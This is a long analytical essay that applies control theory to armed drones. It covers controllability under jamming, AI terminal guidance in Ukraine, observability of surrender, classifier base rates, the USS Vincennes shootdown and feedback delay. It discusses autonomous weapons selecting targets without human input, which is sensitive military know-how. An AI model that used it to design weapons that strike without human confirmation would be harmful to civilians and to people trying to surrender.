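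Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, later proved that a linear system's input-output relation determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable. An engineer who sends the drone steering commands and records its responses will therefore get the same results whether the person below is shooting or holding up a white sheet. This is true even if a camera shows the sheet, because no command affects the sheet.

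Kalman's 1960 paper also gives an example that bears on swarms, in which one input drives two identical subsystems side by side. The input can move them together but can't change a certain difference between them. Suppose two identical drones obey the same radio command, and one is above an army truck while the other is above a farmhouse 200 metres to the east. The operator can send the pair wherever she likes, but the gap stays at 200 metres, so she can't hit the truck without also hitting the farmhouse. The pair fails the rank test, even though each drone's position and velocity pass it when she flies that drone alone.

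### When the radio link fails

The operator's commands travel by radio. If jamming breaks the link, u no longer reaches the drone, and for her B becomes (0, 0, 0). AB and A²B are then zero as well, and the rank falls from 2 to 0. But a drone with a homing computer can still steer itself. The full rule has two inputs:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁u₁(k) + B₂u₂(k)

The operator chooses u₁ and the computer generates u₂. Jamming sets B₁ to zero and leaves B₂ unchanged, so the drone's controllability rank is then 0 for the operator and 2 for the computer. An engineer who reports that a weapon remained controllable until impact therefore needs to specify whether the operator or the computer could control it.

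Ukrainian forces now fight this way on a large scale. Trench Art reports that AI guidance for the last stretch of flight spread in 2025 among short-range first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through a video link, and in 2026 among longer-range fixed-wing drones. A drone with this guidance can hit its target precisely even after the operator has lost contact. According to a Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the drone switches from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach, during which the software analyses live video to identify military equipment. In StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026), the operator's last contribution comes just before this switch. The targeting system finds possible targets, the operator confirms which are real, and the drone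 then needs no further communication.

The best recent figures are for the Hornet, a fixed-wing loitering munition. A defence source told Janes (2026) on 2 September 2026 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in the previous three months, or over a hundred a day. The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Far more drones could carry such systems. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies were building 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, though this figure includes drones both with and without homing. The news agency УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication") reports that the technology can't yet fully replace the operator.

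Armies can also keep the operator in control until impact by flying the drone on a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Russia has invested heavily in this method, but the Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, about a seventh of the price of the spool.

The moral importance of losing the operator's input depends on what people decided beforehand. An operator who has picked out a tank on her screen and confirmed it is in much the same position as an artillery officer who has already fired. She knows what she is attacking, and the Hornet covers the last kilometre in about 36 seconds at its cruising speed of 99 kilometres an hour, as reported by StrategyPage. If the drone instead searches for a target after the link has failed, the last human decision was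 about an area and a type of target, and other people's safety depends on constraints set before launch. Janes describes the Hornet's optical system as capable of autonomous detection, tracking and engagement, so knowing that a Hornet was used in a strike does not establish whether the operator or the drone chose the target.

### Limits on force, fuel and time

The rank test does not account for limits on how hard the controller can push. Kalman proved that inputs can bring a completely controllable continuous-time system to rest in an arbitrarily short time. The mathematics is correct, but no drone could do this. Moving 50 metres sideways in two seconds, as in the example, requires a change in velocity of 50 metres per second within one second, or about five times the acceleration of gravity.

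Engineers account for such limits by calculating the reachable set, which contains every state that permitted inputs can produce from a given starting point in a given time. Suppose the drone can change its sideways speed by at most 10 metres per second each second. If it starts with no sideways movement, it can get at most 10 metres from its aim point after two seconds, 30 metres after three and 60 metres after four. If the explosion must be 50 metres from a child, the operator's command has to take effect at least four seconds before impact. With three seconds left, the reachable set contains no position far enough from the child, though the rank is still 2. A low battery shrinks the set further. With only enough charge for one full push, the drone moves sideways at 10 metres per second and needs six seconds. The operator also needs additional time to notice the child and decide on a veto.

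Kalman cites a result that when inputs are limited in size, the parts of a system that settle down or merely drift remain fully controllable, given enough time, but the parts that grow on their own are controllable only from a bounded region. For example, if a drone's tilt doubles every tenth of a second and its motors can remove at most one degree in that time, they can level it from half a degree in one step. From one degree, their full effort only keeps the tilt at one degree. From one and a half, the tilt grows to two degrees, then three, and the drone falls, even though the rank is the same in all three cases.

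Inputs may also work in only one direction. *Classical controllability* gives the example of a single quantity that the controller can increase or leave alone but never reduce, so it can't go from 1 to 0. This system still meets the rank condition, because that condition allows inputs of any size in either direction. An unpowered glide bomb has a similar limitation, because its guidance can trade height for distance but can't regain much height.

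Controllability also depends on how often the controller can change its command. Kalman describes a completely controllable system with two oscillations, one twice as fast as the other. The system becomes uncontrollable if the controller can change its command only once in each full cycle of the slower oscillation, because the effect of every command then cancels out by the end of the cycle.

An abort button is more limited than any of these inputs, since it only lets the operator choose whether the attack continues or breaks off. By Kalman's standard this is very little control, because she can't send the drone to a place of her choosing. But it might be all that a surrendering crew needs, provided the drone ends up somewhere harmless after breaking off. Morally, the number of states an operator can reach seems to matter less than whether she can reach the ones she would have good reason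 to choose.

### One word in two standards

Two international standards use the word "controllability" for properties that differ from Kalman's and from each other. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) is a general guide for designers and users of AI, and its introduction mentions health care and education. It defines controllability as the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning. To be controllable, a system must be able to represent its state to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state.

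Much of the document concerns handover, in which one controller releases a set of control points, such as switches or signal receivers, and another takes them over. A system that can't listen for instructions or execute them is in an "out of control state", and the first possible cause listed is a communication interruption. By that definition, a drone that has lost contact with its operator and has no other controller is out of control even if it strikes within a metre of its target.

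The words "no other controller" matter, however, because ISO/IEC allow the controller to be an "authorized human or another external agent". A manufacturer could divide the drone's software into a targeting program and a separate program that supervises it, name the supervising program as the controller, and meet both conditions without involving a person. ISO/IEC sensibly describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a controllable system has human oversight.

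ISO 26262 is the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated driving, the standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the persons involved, possibly with support from external measures. Those persons include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle. Part 3 of the standard (ISO, 2018) divides hazards into classes by how many people could avoid the harm. Class C0 hazards are controllable in general. In class C1, more than 99% of average drivers or other road users can avoid the harm, compared with between 90% and 99% in C2 and below 90% in C3.

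ISO's examples show that its measure of controllability is very different from the power to steer. A window that closes by itself while the car is moving is in C1, because almost anyone would pull their arm out of the way. A bus door that opens beside a standing passenger is in C2, because the passenger can grab a handrail. Failed brakes are in C3, and so is a highly automated driving function with the driver out of the loop, where ISO expects no attempt to hold the intended path. Nobody sends the window or the bus door any input, so by the ISO/IEC definition neither is controllable at that moment. Applied literally to weapons, ISO's measure would rate a loud, slow drone as highly controllable, because most people in the target area could run away from it.

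The class helps to determine how rigorously the manufacturer must guard against the fault. For the severest injuries in the most common driving situations, a C3 hazard requires the strictest of four safety levels, while a C1 hazard requires the level two below that. Manufacturers can therefore do less engineering if they can show that people will cope with the fault. ISO accepts 20 valid test runs in which every driver succeeds as support for a C2 rating, although this establishes a success rate of only 85% with 95% confidence, and C2 requires at least 90%. Establishing 90% with the same confidence would take 29 runs without a failure, and establishing 99% would take 299. ISO acknowledges that a test for C1 may be impractical and allows expert judgement instead. An arms manufacturer who adopted the same scheme would have a reason to assume that operators are very capable.

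Still, ISO 26262 measures how well people can use the available inputs, which Kalman and ISO/IEC leave out. It counts how many people would actually avoid the harm. A driver who freezes would not avoid it, even with a brake pedal that works perfectly.

### Causing and controlling

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (2019) that causation differs from control, using remote control and ballistic trajectories to show the difference. An artillery officer causes her shell's impact but can't redirect the shell after firing it, whereas a pilot with a working radio link can keep changing where a drone will go.

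*Extended Control Systems* (Gentry, 2020) quotes an earlier definition by Dennett, in which A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal range of states A wants it to be in. This resembles Kalman's definition, but it refers to B's "normal range" rather than "any state", which suits a drone with weak motors better. It also includes what the controller wants, which the rank test does not. Gentry explains that these wants needn't be human, so in this sense a camera's autofocus wants a sharp picture.

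Gentry describes a sports photographer who controls an autofocus system, which in turn controls the lenses. A person's control extends to a device in this way if the device processes information about the thing it controls, and the person expects suitable results from the device and has delegated the task to it. An operator who confirms a tank and leaves the approach to the homing computer appears to meet these criteria, even under jamming. But Gentry takes no position on whether this kind of control matters morally. If control is a "thin" notion, it has no bearing on debates about responsibility.

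In *The contours of control* (2013), the philosopher Joshua Shepherd uses a baseball example to show that a person's intention can cause exactly the result he intended even though he hardly controls it. Frankie, a hopeless batter, shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings wildly and hits one. The example is awkward for anyone who equates control with Kalman's property, because there was a swing that would send the ball over the fence, and Frankie produced it.

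Frankie would not have been able to do it again if the ball had come in a little faster or an inch higher, or if his muscles had been slightly more tired. Shepherd therefore measures the control a person has as a success rate. He holds the person's intention fixed, varies the circumstances across a large and well-chosen set, and counts how often the person succeeds. Bill, who plays darts, hits the bullseye 11 times in 100, so his degree of control is 0.11. It is 0.46 if landing within one inch of the bullseye is close enough, and 0.82 if five inches is.

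The choice of circumstances affects the result just as much. Shepherd's amateur dart player is quite good in his own pub with his own darts, but other pubs and other darts distract him. A professional does well almost anywhere. A homing drone that hits nine vehicles out of ten on an empty plain might do much worse in a town, among decoys and delivery vans. Shepherd thinks a person's "total control" has no precise meaning, and the same must be true of a weapon's.

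ISO's classes are also success rates, but they measure how many drivers succeed in the same situation, while Shepherd considers how often one person succeeds across many situations. Assessing a weapon requires varying both the operator and the situation, since different operators will use it in places its designers never saw. A single accurate strike is weak evidence of control on either measure. Shepherd recalls the philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a man who shoots at his enemy and misses by a mile, but startles a herd of pigs that trample the enemy to death. The man gets the result he wanted, but in a way that would almost never work again.

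### Steering and reasons

Shepherd's measure is more demanding than Kalman's, but both are defined relative to a goal, and neither measures whether that goal is good. Kalman set the desired state at zero for simplicity, and the theorems would be the same for any other choice. Bill's score would still be 0.11 if somebody had pinned the dartboard to a sleeping man.

The drone example shows why no refinement of the rank test could change this. The matrix [B, AB, A²B] is made from A and B alone, so it does not depend on the input u or on the rule by which anyone chooses u. Suppose one operator attacks if s is 1 and steers away if s is 0. Another never checks s and attacks every time. A third looks for people with their hands up, because they are easier to hit. The matrix, its rank and the reachable set are the same for all three, and if the operators are equally skilled, they will be equally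 good at putting the drone where they want it.

The theory of guidance control does distinguish the three operators, because it concerns how each one's choice of u would change if the facts about the person changed. The second operator's commands don't depend on s at all. The third operator's do, but he treats surrender as an opportunity to attack, when it is a reason to hold fire. The first operator needs a working link to spare someone who surrenders after launch, and the third could use the same link to attack that person.

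## Observability and knowledge of what is being attacked

An operator with a working abort link can spare people who surrender after launch only if she learns that they have surrendered. Engineers likewise have to know what state a system is in before they can correct it. Kalman also exactly defined observability, the property that lets someone who knows a system's rules work out its state from its inputs and outputs over time.

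### The observability test

The drone in the steering example had three state variables: its sideways position p, its sideways velocity v, and the status s of the person at the target. Engineers describe the sensors with one more equation:

y(k) = Cx(k)

Here y(k) is the reading at step k, and C is a row of numbers that describes how the reading depends on the state. If the only sensor is a satellite positioning receiver, which measures p, then C is (1, 0, 0).

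It takes two position readings to find the drone's velocity. If the drone is 40 metres to the right of its aim point at step 0 and 30 metres to the right at step 1, its velocity at step 0 was −10 metres per second. The operator knows what she commanded and can subtract its effect from the readings, as Stanford's lecture slides *Observability and state estimation* explain. After that, the first reading is Cx(0), the second is CAx(0) and the third is CA²x(0). The rows C, CA and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹ form the observability matrix, and the system is observable if this matrix has rank n. If n readings are not enough to recover the state, further readings from the same sensor won't help.

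For the drone, the matrix looks like this:

| | p | v | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CA | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CA² | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last row is twice the middle row minus the top one, so the rank is 2. The operator can recover p and v but not s, because the column under s contains only zeros.

The zeros for s are a serious defect here, although they did no harm in the controllability matrix, because the operator has good reason to act differently when s changes and nothing she receives depends on s.

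The result depends on the sensor as well as the drone. With a speed sensor in place of the positioning receiver, C is (0, 1, 0), every row of the matrix is the same, and the rank is 1. The operator knows the drone's speed but can't work out its position unless she knows where it started. A sensor that measured s directly would add a row with a 1 in the last column and raise the rank to 3, but no such sensor exists. Cameras measure light and microphones measure sound, and someone or something has to infer a person's status from them.

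### States that no algorithm can tell apart

MIT OpenCourseWare defines an unobservable state as one that produces the same outputs as the zero state, whatever the inputs. In a linear system, two states that differ by an unobservable state therefore always produce identical readings. According to Stanford's slides, no signal processing can then deduce the state.

The reasoning applies beyond linear systems. If two states produce the same readings, a program that computes its answer from those readings must give the same answer for both. A program that guesses at random will guess with the same odds for both. A larger neural network has the same limitation, and so does a human analyst looking at the same screen. Past data may show that one state is more common, which makes it the better guess, but they don't show which state this person is in.

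The operator has to change the readings to tell the two states apart. She can add a sensor, fly closer, look from another angle or wait. She can also do something that people in different states would react to differently, such as broadcasting a warning and watching who takes cover. This last method has no equivalent in the linear model, where the effect of a command on the readings doesn't depend on the state. It fails when the reactions are the same, as when a wounded man can't move and a sniper chooses not to.

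### When surrender is observable

Under the law of war, whether a person may be attacked depends largely on their status. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists the people attackers must spare, including civilians not taking a direct part in hostilities, people in the enemy's power, people left defenceless by wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not among them.

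Some protected places are easy to recognize. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes an ordinary object-detection program finding the red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It rates the recognition of other protected people and places as anything from easy to difficult, but not impossible. But *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people carry no emblem, so a weapon would have to infer from optical and infrared images that they are wounded, unarmed or surrendering. The paper proposes that weapons should do this, which would move the burden of identification from the people who need protection to those attacking them.

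The philosopher Robert Sparrow gives the fullest discussion of surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He suggests that a machine might identify enemy soldiers by looking for a heat signature the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This rule shows how sensor readings can fail to capture a person's status. A soldier who has just laid his rifle at his feet and raised his hands could still satisfy it, and those two sensors may not distinguish him from a soldier who is about to fire. A camera would show the difference, so a better sensor would solve the problem in this case.

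Sparrow expected the perceptual task to remain hard for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved enormously since he wrote, so this part of his argument is now much weaker. He also argues that recognising surrender ultimately requires recognising intentions, because the actions that indicate surrender vary between countries and kinds of military unit. The person surrendering must intend to stop fighting, intend to communicate this, and intend to do so in a way the enemy could not reasonably miss.

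Even a perfect sensor can't always reveal intentions. Soldiers who fake a surrender to ambush their captors commit perfidy, a war crime, and they try to look exactly like soldiers who mean it. The two groups may be indistinguishable at that moment, but context sometimes helps to tell them apart. If the same unit raised a white flag an hour ago and then opened fire, an observer has a reason to be suspicious. Sparrow warns, however, that the observer would need to be very confident both that the earlier surrender was false and that the unit's intentions are the same now. A weapon that can't recognise perfidy is easy to exploit, because its targets can signal surrender whenever it approaches and resume fighting when it leaves. This gives armies a military reason to make their weapons slow to accept a surrender.

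The law partly avoids the problem of hidden intentions by protecting anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he doesn't then fight or try to escape. It also protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. It seems better to read those circumstances as including the choice of sensor, so that a commander who chose not to fit a camera can't use its absence to excuse a failure to notice a white sheet. Accepting that excuse would reward armies for using weapons that can't detect surrender, and it would fit badly with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

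Sparrow considers several ways around the difficulty. A human could approve each attack, but the weapon could then no longer operate without communications, and that ability is one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons. The weapon could attack only units that are actively firing, but enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near. All military units could carry surrender beacons. A beacon would add a row to the observability matrix with a nonzero entry under s, but only for people who have one and can switch it on. An unconscious soldier could not do so, and a treacherous soldier might use a beacon to fake surrender. Sparrow thinks none of these measures would entirely succeed. He also doubts whether troops can properly surrender to a machine that has no means of taking them prisoner.

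According to Walsroder Zeitung's *Ukraine-Krieg* (2026), the Ukrainian army says it captured more than 250 Russian soldiers in a counteroffensive in the Donbas, using ground robots placed behind Russian lines. The robots were remote-controlled, so people presumably still had to recognise that the soldiers were surrendering.

Sparrow describes three standards for how reliable recognition should be. A machine could match what human soldiers actually achieve, including the careless ones, or what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort. The third standard is near perfection, on the ground that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all and that machines need not share human limits. He doesn't choose between them, but he thinks people who judge the rules of war by their consequences should accept the lowest standard, since any machine that met it would save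 lives. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is similarly favourable. It defends autonomous weapons against the objection that they miss subtle cues and describes them as a step towards less brutal warfare.

### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

Real sensors are noisy, which is a different problem from unobservability. Suppose each reading of the drone's position may be wrong by up to 2 metres. A velocity worked out from two readings one second apart may then be wrong by up to 4 metres per second. If the drone flies steadily and the readings are ten seconds apart, the error is at most 0.4 metres per second. Taking readings over a longer time can therefore reduce the error caused by noise, but it can't recover a state that the readings don't depend on.

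Noise in observing a person's status takes the form of misclassification, and its effects are easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical district of 2,000 people, 100 (5%) are combatants. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, uses drone video to label each person as a combatant or a civilian, and it is 95% accurate on both groups. It correctly flags 95 of the 100 combatants, but it also flags 5% of the 1,900 civilians, which is another 95 people. Half of the 190 people it flags are therefore civilians.

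The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a flagged person is a combatant:

(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.5

The percentage of civilians among those flagged depends heavily on how many of the people in the area are combatants. If half are combatants, as they might be near a front line, only 5% of those flagged are civilians. If 1% are combatants, the figure is about 84%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy in all three places. The same arithmetic applies to human observers. A sentry who is right about 95% of the people she sees will also be wrong about half of those she takes for combatants in the first district.

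To reduce the civilian share of those flagged in that district to 5% while still catching 95 combatants, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 5 of the 1,900 civilians. That is an error rate of about 0.26%, 19 times lower than before. Adding a second classifier may be easier. If two classifiers with the original accuracy make independent errors, about 90 combatants and only about 5 civilians will be flagged by both.

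Independent measurements are hard to get, and repeating a measurement removes only the errors that change from one measurement to the next. Both programs may classify a farmer with a spade over his shoulder as armed in every frame. If they learned from the same pictures, they may also rely on the same irrelevant feature that happened to appear with combatants in those pictures.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. It doesn't give a percentage, but an even chance is surely doubt. A system that attacked everyone the classifier flagged would attack 95 civilians while working to specification.

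### What a soldier needs in order to know

Philosophers traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, applies this analysis to a soldier who has to judge whether someone is a civilian. Her belief that the person is a civilian may be false, because the person has hidden a weapon. She may have good evidence that the person is a civilian but not believe it, because she suspects that the enemy has tampered with her intelligence. Or her belief may be true but poorly justified. In Devitt's example, she believes the person is a civilian because she sees staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières helping them, but the charity treats fighters too.

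In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that someone can have a justified true belief and still lack knowledge. Devitt gives a wartime version. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a building she may lawfully attack. Her data feed, which has always been reliable, shows civilians walking in front of it. The enemy has taken over the feed and inserted false civilians to stop her from firing, but real civilians happen to be walking past at the same time. Her belief that civilians are there is true, and the feed's record justifies it, but she seems to be right only by luck.

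Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, published in 1981, explains what is missing. On Devitt's statement of it, the soldier knows that a person is a civilian if four conditions hold:

1. The person is a civilian.
2. The soldier believes that the person is a civilian.
3. If the person were not a civilian, the soldier would not believe it.
4. If the person were a civilian, the soldier would believe it.

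The soldier in the tank fails the third condition. If the street had been empty, the false feed would have shown the same civilians and she would have believed the same thing.

An engineer would reach this verdict by a different route. The soldier assumes that the readings depend on the street, as they did when the feed was genuine, but in the feed she is actually receiving, the entry for civilians is zero. The Gettier case is therefore a case of unobservability hidden by a coincidence. It also shows a limit of certificates of observability. An engineer calculates the matrix for the sensors as designed, so the certificate does not account for an enemy who changes C unnoticed by replacing the signal.

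Nozick's third and fourth conditions and the rank test all concern what would have happened in other possible states, and they require different states to affect the observer differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition extends this idea from beliefs to what a weapon does. The rank test is stricter in one way, since it requires readings that distinguish every pair of states, however far-fetched. A soldier rarely needs that much detail, because she can safely confuse two states if she ought to do the same thing in both, such as a truck carrying shells and a truck carrying rifles.

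### Where observability and knowledge part

A system is observable if its readings contain enough information to recover its state, even if nobody reads them. Devitt's two archers help to show how this differs from having a belief about the state. The expert sets up her shot, senses the changing wind and releases the arrow during a lull. The novice wants to hit the bullseye just as much but shoots without considering the wind or his own condition. Devitt says that only the expert has meaningful control. The wind is equally observable to both archers because it blows on both, but only the expert uses what she feels to form a belief about when to shoot.

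Knowledge also requires the belief to have the right basis. Devitt adopts the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that a belief should be true because of the believer's competence, just as an arrow should hit its target because of the archer's skill. If a gust of wind carries a skilled archer's bad shot into the bullseye, the archer was lucky. Sosa calls true belief that comes from competence "animal knowledge". People have "reflective knowledge" when they also understand how they came to their beliefs and why they can rely on them. A fighter pilot may have animal knowledge of how to evade detection without being able to explain it.

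Devitt proposes combining these ideas with probabilities. A drone could fly and interpret its video on likelihoods alone, but lethal targeting would require reflective knowledge, with appropriate human input. The proposal sensibly demands more where mistakes are worse. She also argues that testing can establish the reliability of a program whose workings nobody can explain. But reliability has more than one meaning here. The classifier in the district comes close to satisfying Nozick's third condition for each combatant it flags, because it would probably not have flagged that person if he had been a civilian. Yet anyone who relies on its flags will be wrong half the time. An operator who knows its accuracy but not the proportion of combatants in the district is therefore not justified in believing what it indicates.

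An autonomous weapon may have all the facts about a target without understanding their moral significance. Devitt begins with a story from Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, about a little girl herding goats in Afghanistan who circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. He and his comrades didn't target her. Devitt observes that an autonomous weapon might have done so, perhaps legally. Good sensors could have detected the radio and estimated her age. Every relevant fact could have been observable and correctly represented in the software without anything in it corresponding to the soldiers' recognition that they should not shoot this child. A programmer could add a rule against attacking children, but the programmer, not the weapon, would understand the reason for it.

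### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the southern Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which combined radar, computers, displays and missiles. Aegis recorded its data on tape, so the U.S. Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the system's measurements with what the crew said and remembered.

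The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away. The radar operators could not tell how large a contact was, so they could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter on the same path by radar. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised the ship's Aegis system as able to identify aircraft types.

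Transponders, which answer radio queries with codes, might have helped distinguish the airliner from an F-14. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. But the sailor responsible for identification also saw a Mode II code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. According to U.S. Department of Defense investigators, he had selected the airliner on his console but left his transponder reader set to a range near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, but the crew labelled the airliner an F-14.

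Aegis measured the altitude correctly throughout. The aircraft climbed continuously, passing 11,000 feet about 15 miles from the ship and reaching 13,500 feet when the missiles hit. Yet in the last minute a petty officer reported over the internal voice circuit that it was descending, and several others in the control room later remembered a descent. Captain William Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports.

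Small read-outs at the consoles showed the correct altitude. The large screens that Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time, and he was busy with the gunboats. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out in front of him but accepted the spoken reports. The altitude was therefore observable, but Rogers, who was deciding whether to fire, did not know it. In Nozick's terms, he believed that the aircraft was descending and would have believed it whether or not it was.

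Nobody has fully explained the error. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The investigators also thought the petty officer might have read out ranges that others heard as altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself. Memory was unreliable too. One man recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles, which matched a real measurement, but that measurement came 33 seconds after the missiles had struck, when the aircraft was falling.

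According to a later account, Cox's *The Fog of War* (2018), the system had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier, so when Rogers asked about 4474, he was given accurate information about the wrong aircraft. The inquiry had found no mix-up of tracks on the data link between ships. But its timeline shows that a console operator briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the launch, and that this track was moving at 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the airliner's speed as about 445 or 450 knots, although it was flying at about 380. Cox's explanation accounts for this better than stress alone does, but it isn't proven.

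The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crowe thought a correct report would probably not have changed the decision to fire, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack, and this one was flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The investigators wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

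The best evidence that the crew could have done better comes from another ship. Cox recounts that Commander David Carlson of the frigate USS Sides saw the aircraft climbing steadily and detected none of the radio emissions typical of an F-14. He had his missile radar illuminate it, which would probably have made a fighter pilot react, but the aircraft did not respond. He concluded that it was an airliner, but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that it had better information. Carlson had an easier task, since the aircraft was not flying towards him and he was not in a gun battle. Still, with a less capable ship, he identified the aircraft correctly by combining several inconclusive clues.

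The false belief that the aircraft was descending persisted after the engagement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. After the inquiry, he recommended that the navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. This change would have shown Rogers that the aircraft was climbing, but the screens would have shown the same word for a climbing F-14.

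## Feedback, delay and irreversible harm

On USS Vincennes, read-outs in the control room showed the airliner's correct altitude, but Captain Rogers learned it too late to use it in his decision to fire. A measurement improves control only if it arrives in time to change the next action. If it arrives late and the controller acts on it anyway, the error can grow.

### Open and closed loops

The heating timer and the unguided shell are open loops because their controllers receive no information about the result. In a closed loop, the controller receives measurements of the result. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* gives the example of a car's cruise control, which subtracts the speedometer reading from the driver's set speed and uses the difference to adjust the throttle. If the set speed is 65 miles per hour and the car is doing 70, the error is −5 and the throttle closes a little.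 This is negative feedback, because the correction opposes the error. If a mechanic wired the throttle control backwards, excess speed would open the throttle and make the car go even faster, which is positive feedback.

The cruise control needs no information about hills, headwinds or trailers, because they all show up as changes in speed. Feedback can therefore cope with disturbances that nobody foresaw. But the loop controls only what it senses. If the speedometer reads 5 miles per hour too low, a cruise control set to 65 will hold the car at 70 and register no error.

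### Purpose as negative feedback

Anti-aircraft gunners in the Second World War had to aim at a place the enemy plane had not reached yet, and they couldn't correct a shell in flight. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict from tracking data where the plane would be when the shell arrived. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one.

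Wiener and Bigelow developed the idea with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. Their 1943 paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not because it moves towards no final condition, even though people design clocks for a purpose. The paper also narrowed the word "teleological", which philosophers had used for explanations by purposes, to mean behaviour controlled by negative feedback.

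"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time, but that the signal need not continue. A frog that sees a fly strikes so fast that its nerves probably have no time to correct the movement. Similarly, a gunner who identifies a bunker and fires an unguided shell cannot correct its path, while a homing drone keeps correcting its course until impact.

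The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised this account in 1950, arguing that nobody can identify the goal of an inanimate object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also ends up in pieces on the seabed, and its movements alone don't show why the ship should count as its goal rather than the seabed. Taylor also pointed out that people look for things that don't exist, and such things can't send signals.

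The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried Taylor's criticism and the reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. In it, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They defended purpose as a way of classifying observable behaviour, and said scientists should study such behaviour by the same methods in people and machines. Taylor answered that they had clarified their position but left the fundamental questions open, and he offered his own account of purpose in terms of desires and beliefs.

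Both sides had a point. An engineer who treats the torpedo as goal-directed will correctly predict, without a theory of desire, that it turns when the ship turns. But if the torpedo sinks a hospital ship, we will want to know who intended it to hit which target, and we can't learn that from its feedback loop.

### Why late correction must be gentle

Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how feedback goes wrong. A machine chasing a moving light may overshoot, turn back too hard, overshoot further on the other side and finally miss. They compared this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water, and whose hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

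A short calculation shows how delay can cause this. Let x(k) be a drone's sideways distance from its intended path at step k. At each step the controller removes a fraction K of the distance it measured d steps earlier:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K·x(k−d)

The gain, K, measures how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose the drone has been flying steadily 10 metres to the right of its path when the corrections begin. The table shows its distance from the path in metres, with negative values to the left.

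| Step | K = 0.8, no delay | K = 0.8, one step's delay | K = 0.8, two steps' delay | K = 0.3, two steps' delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −15.6 | −1.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | −10.8 | −2.3 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.4 | −2.6 |
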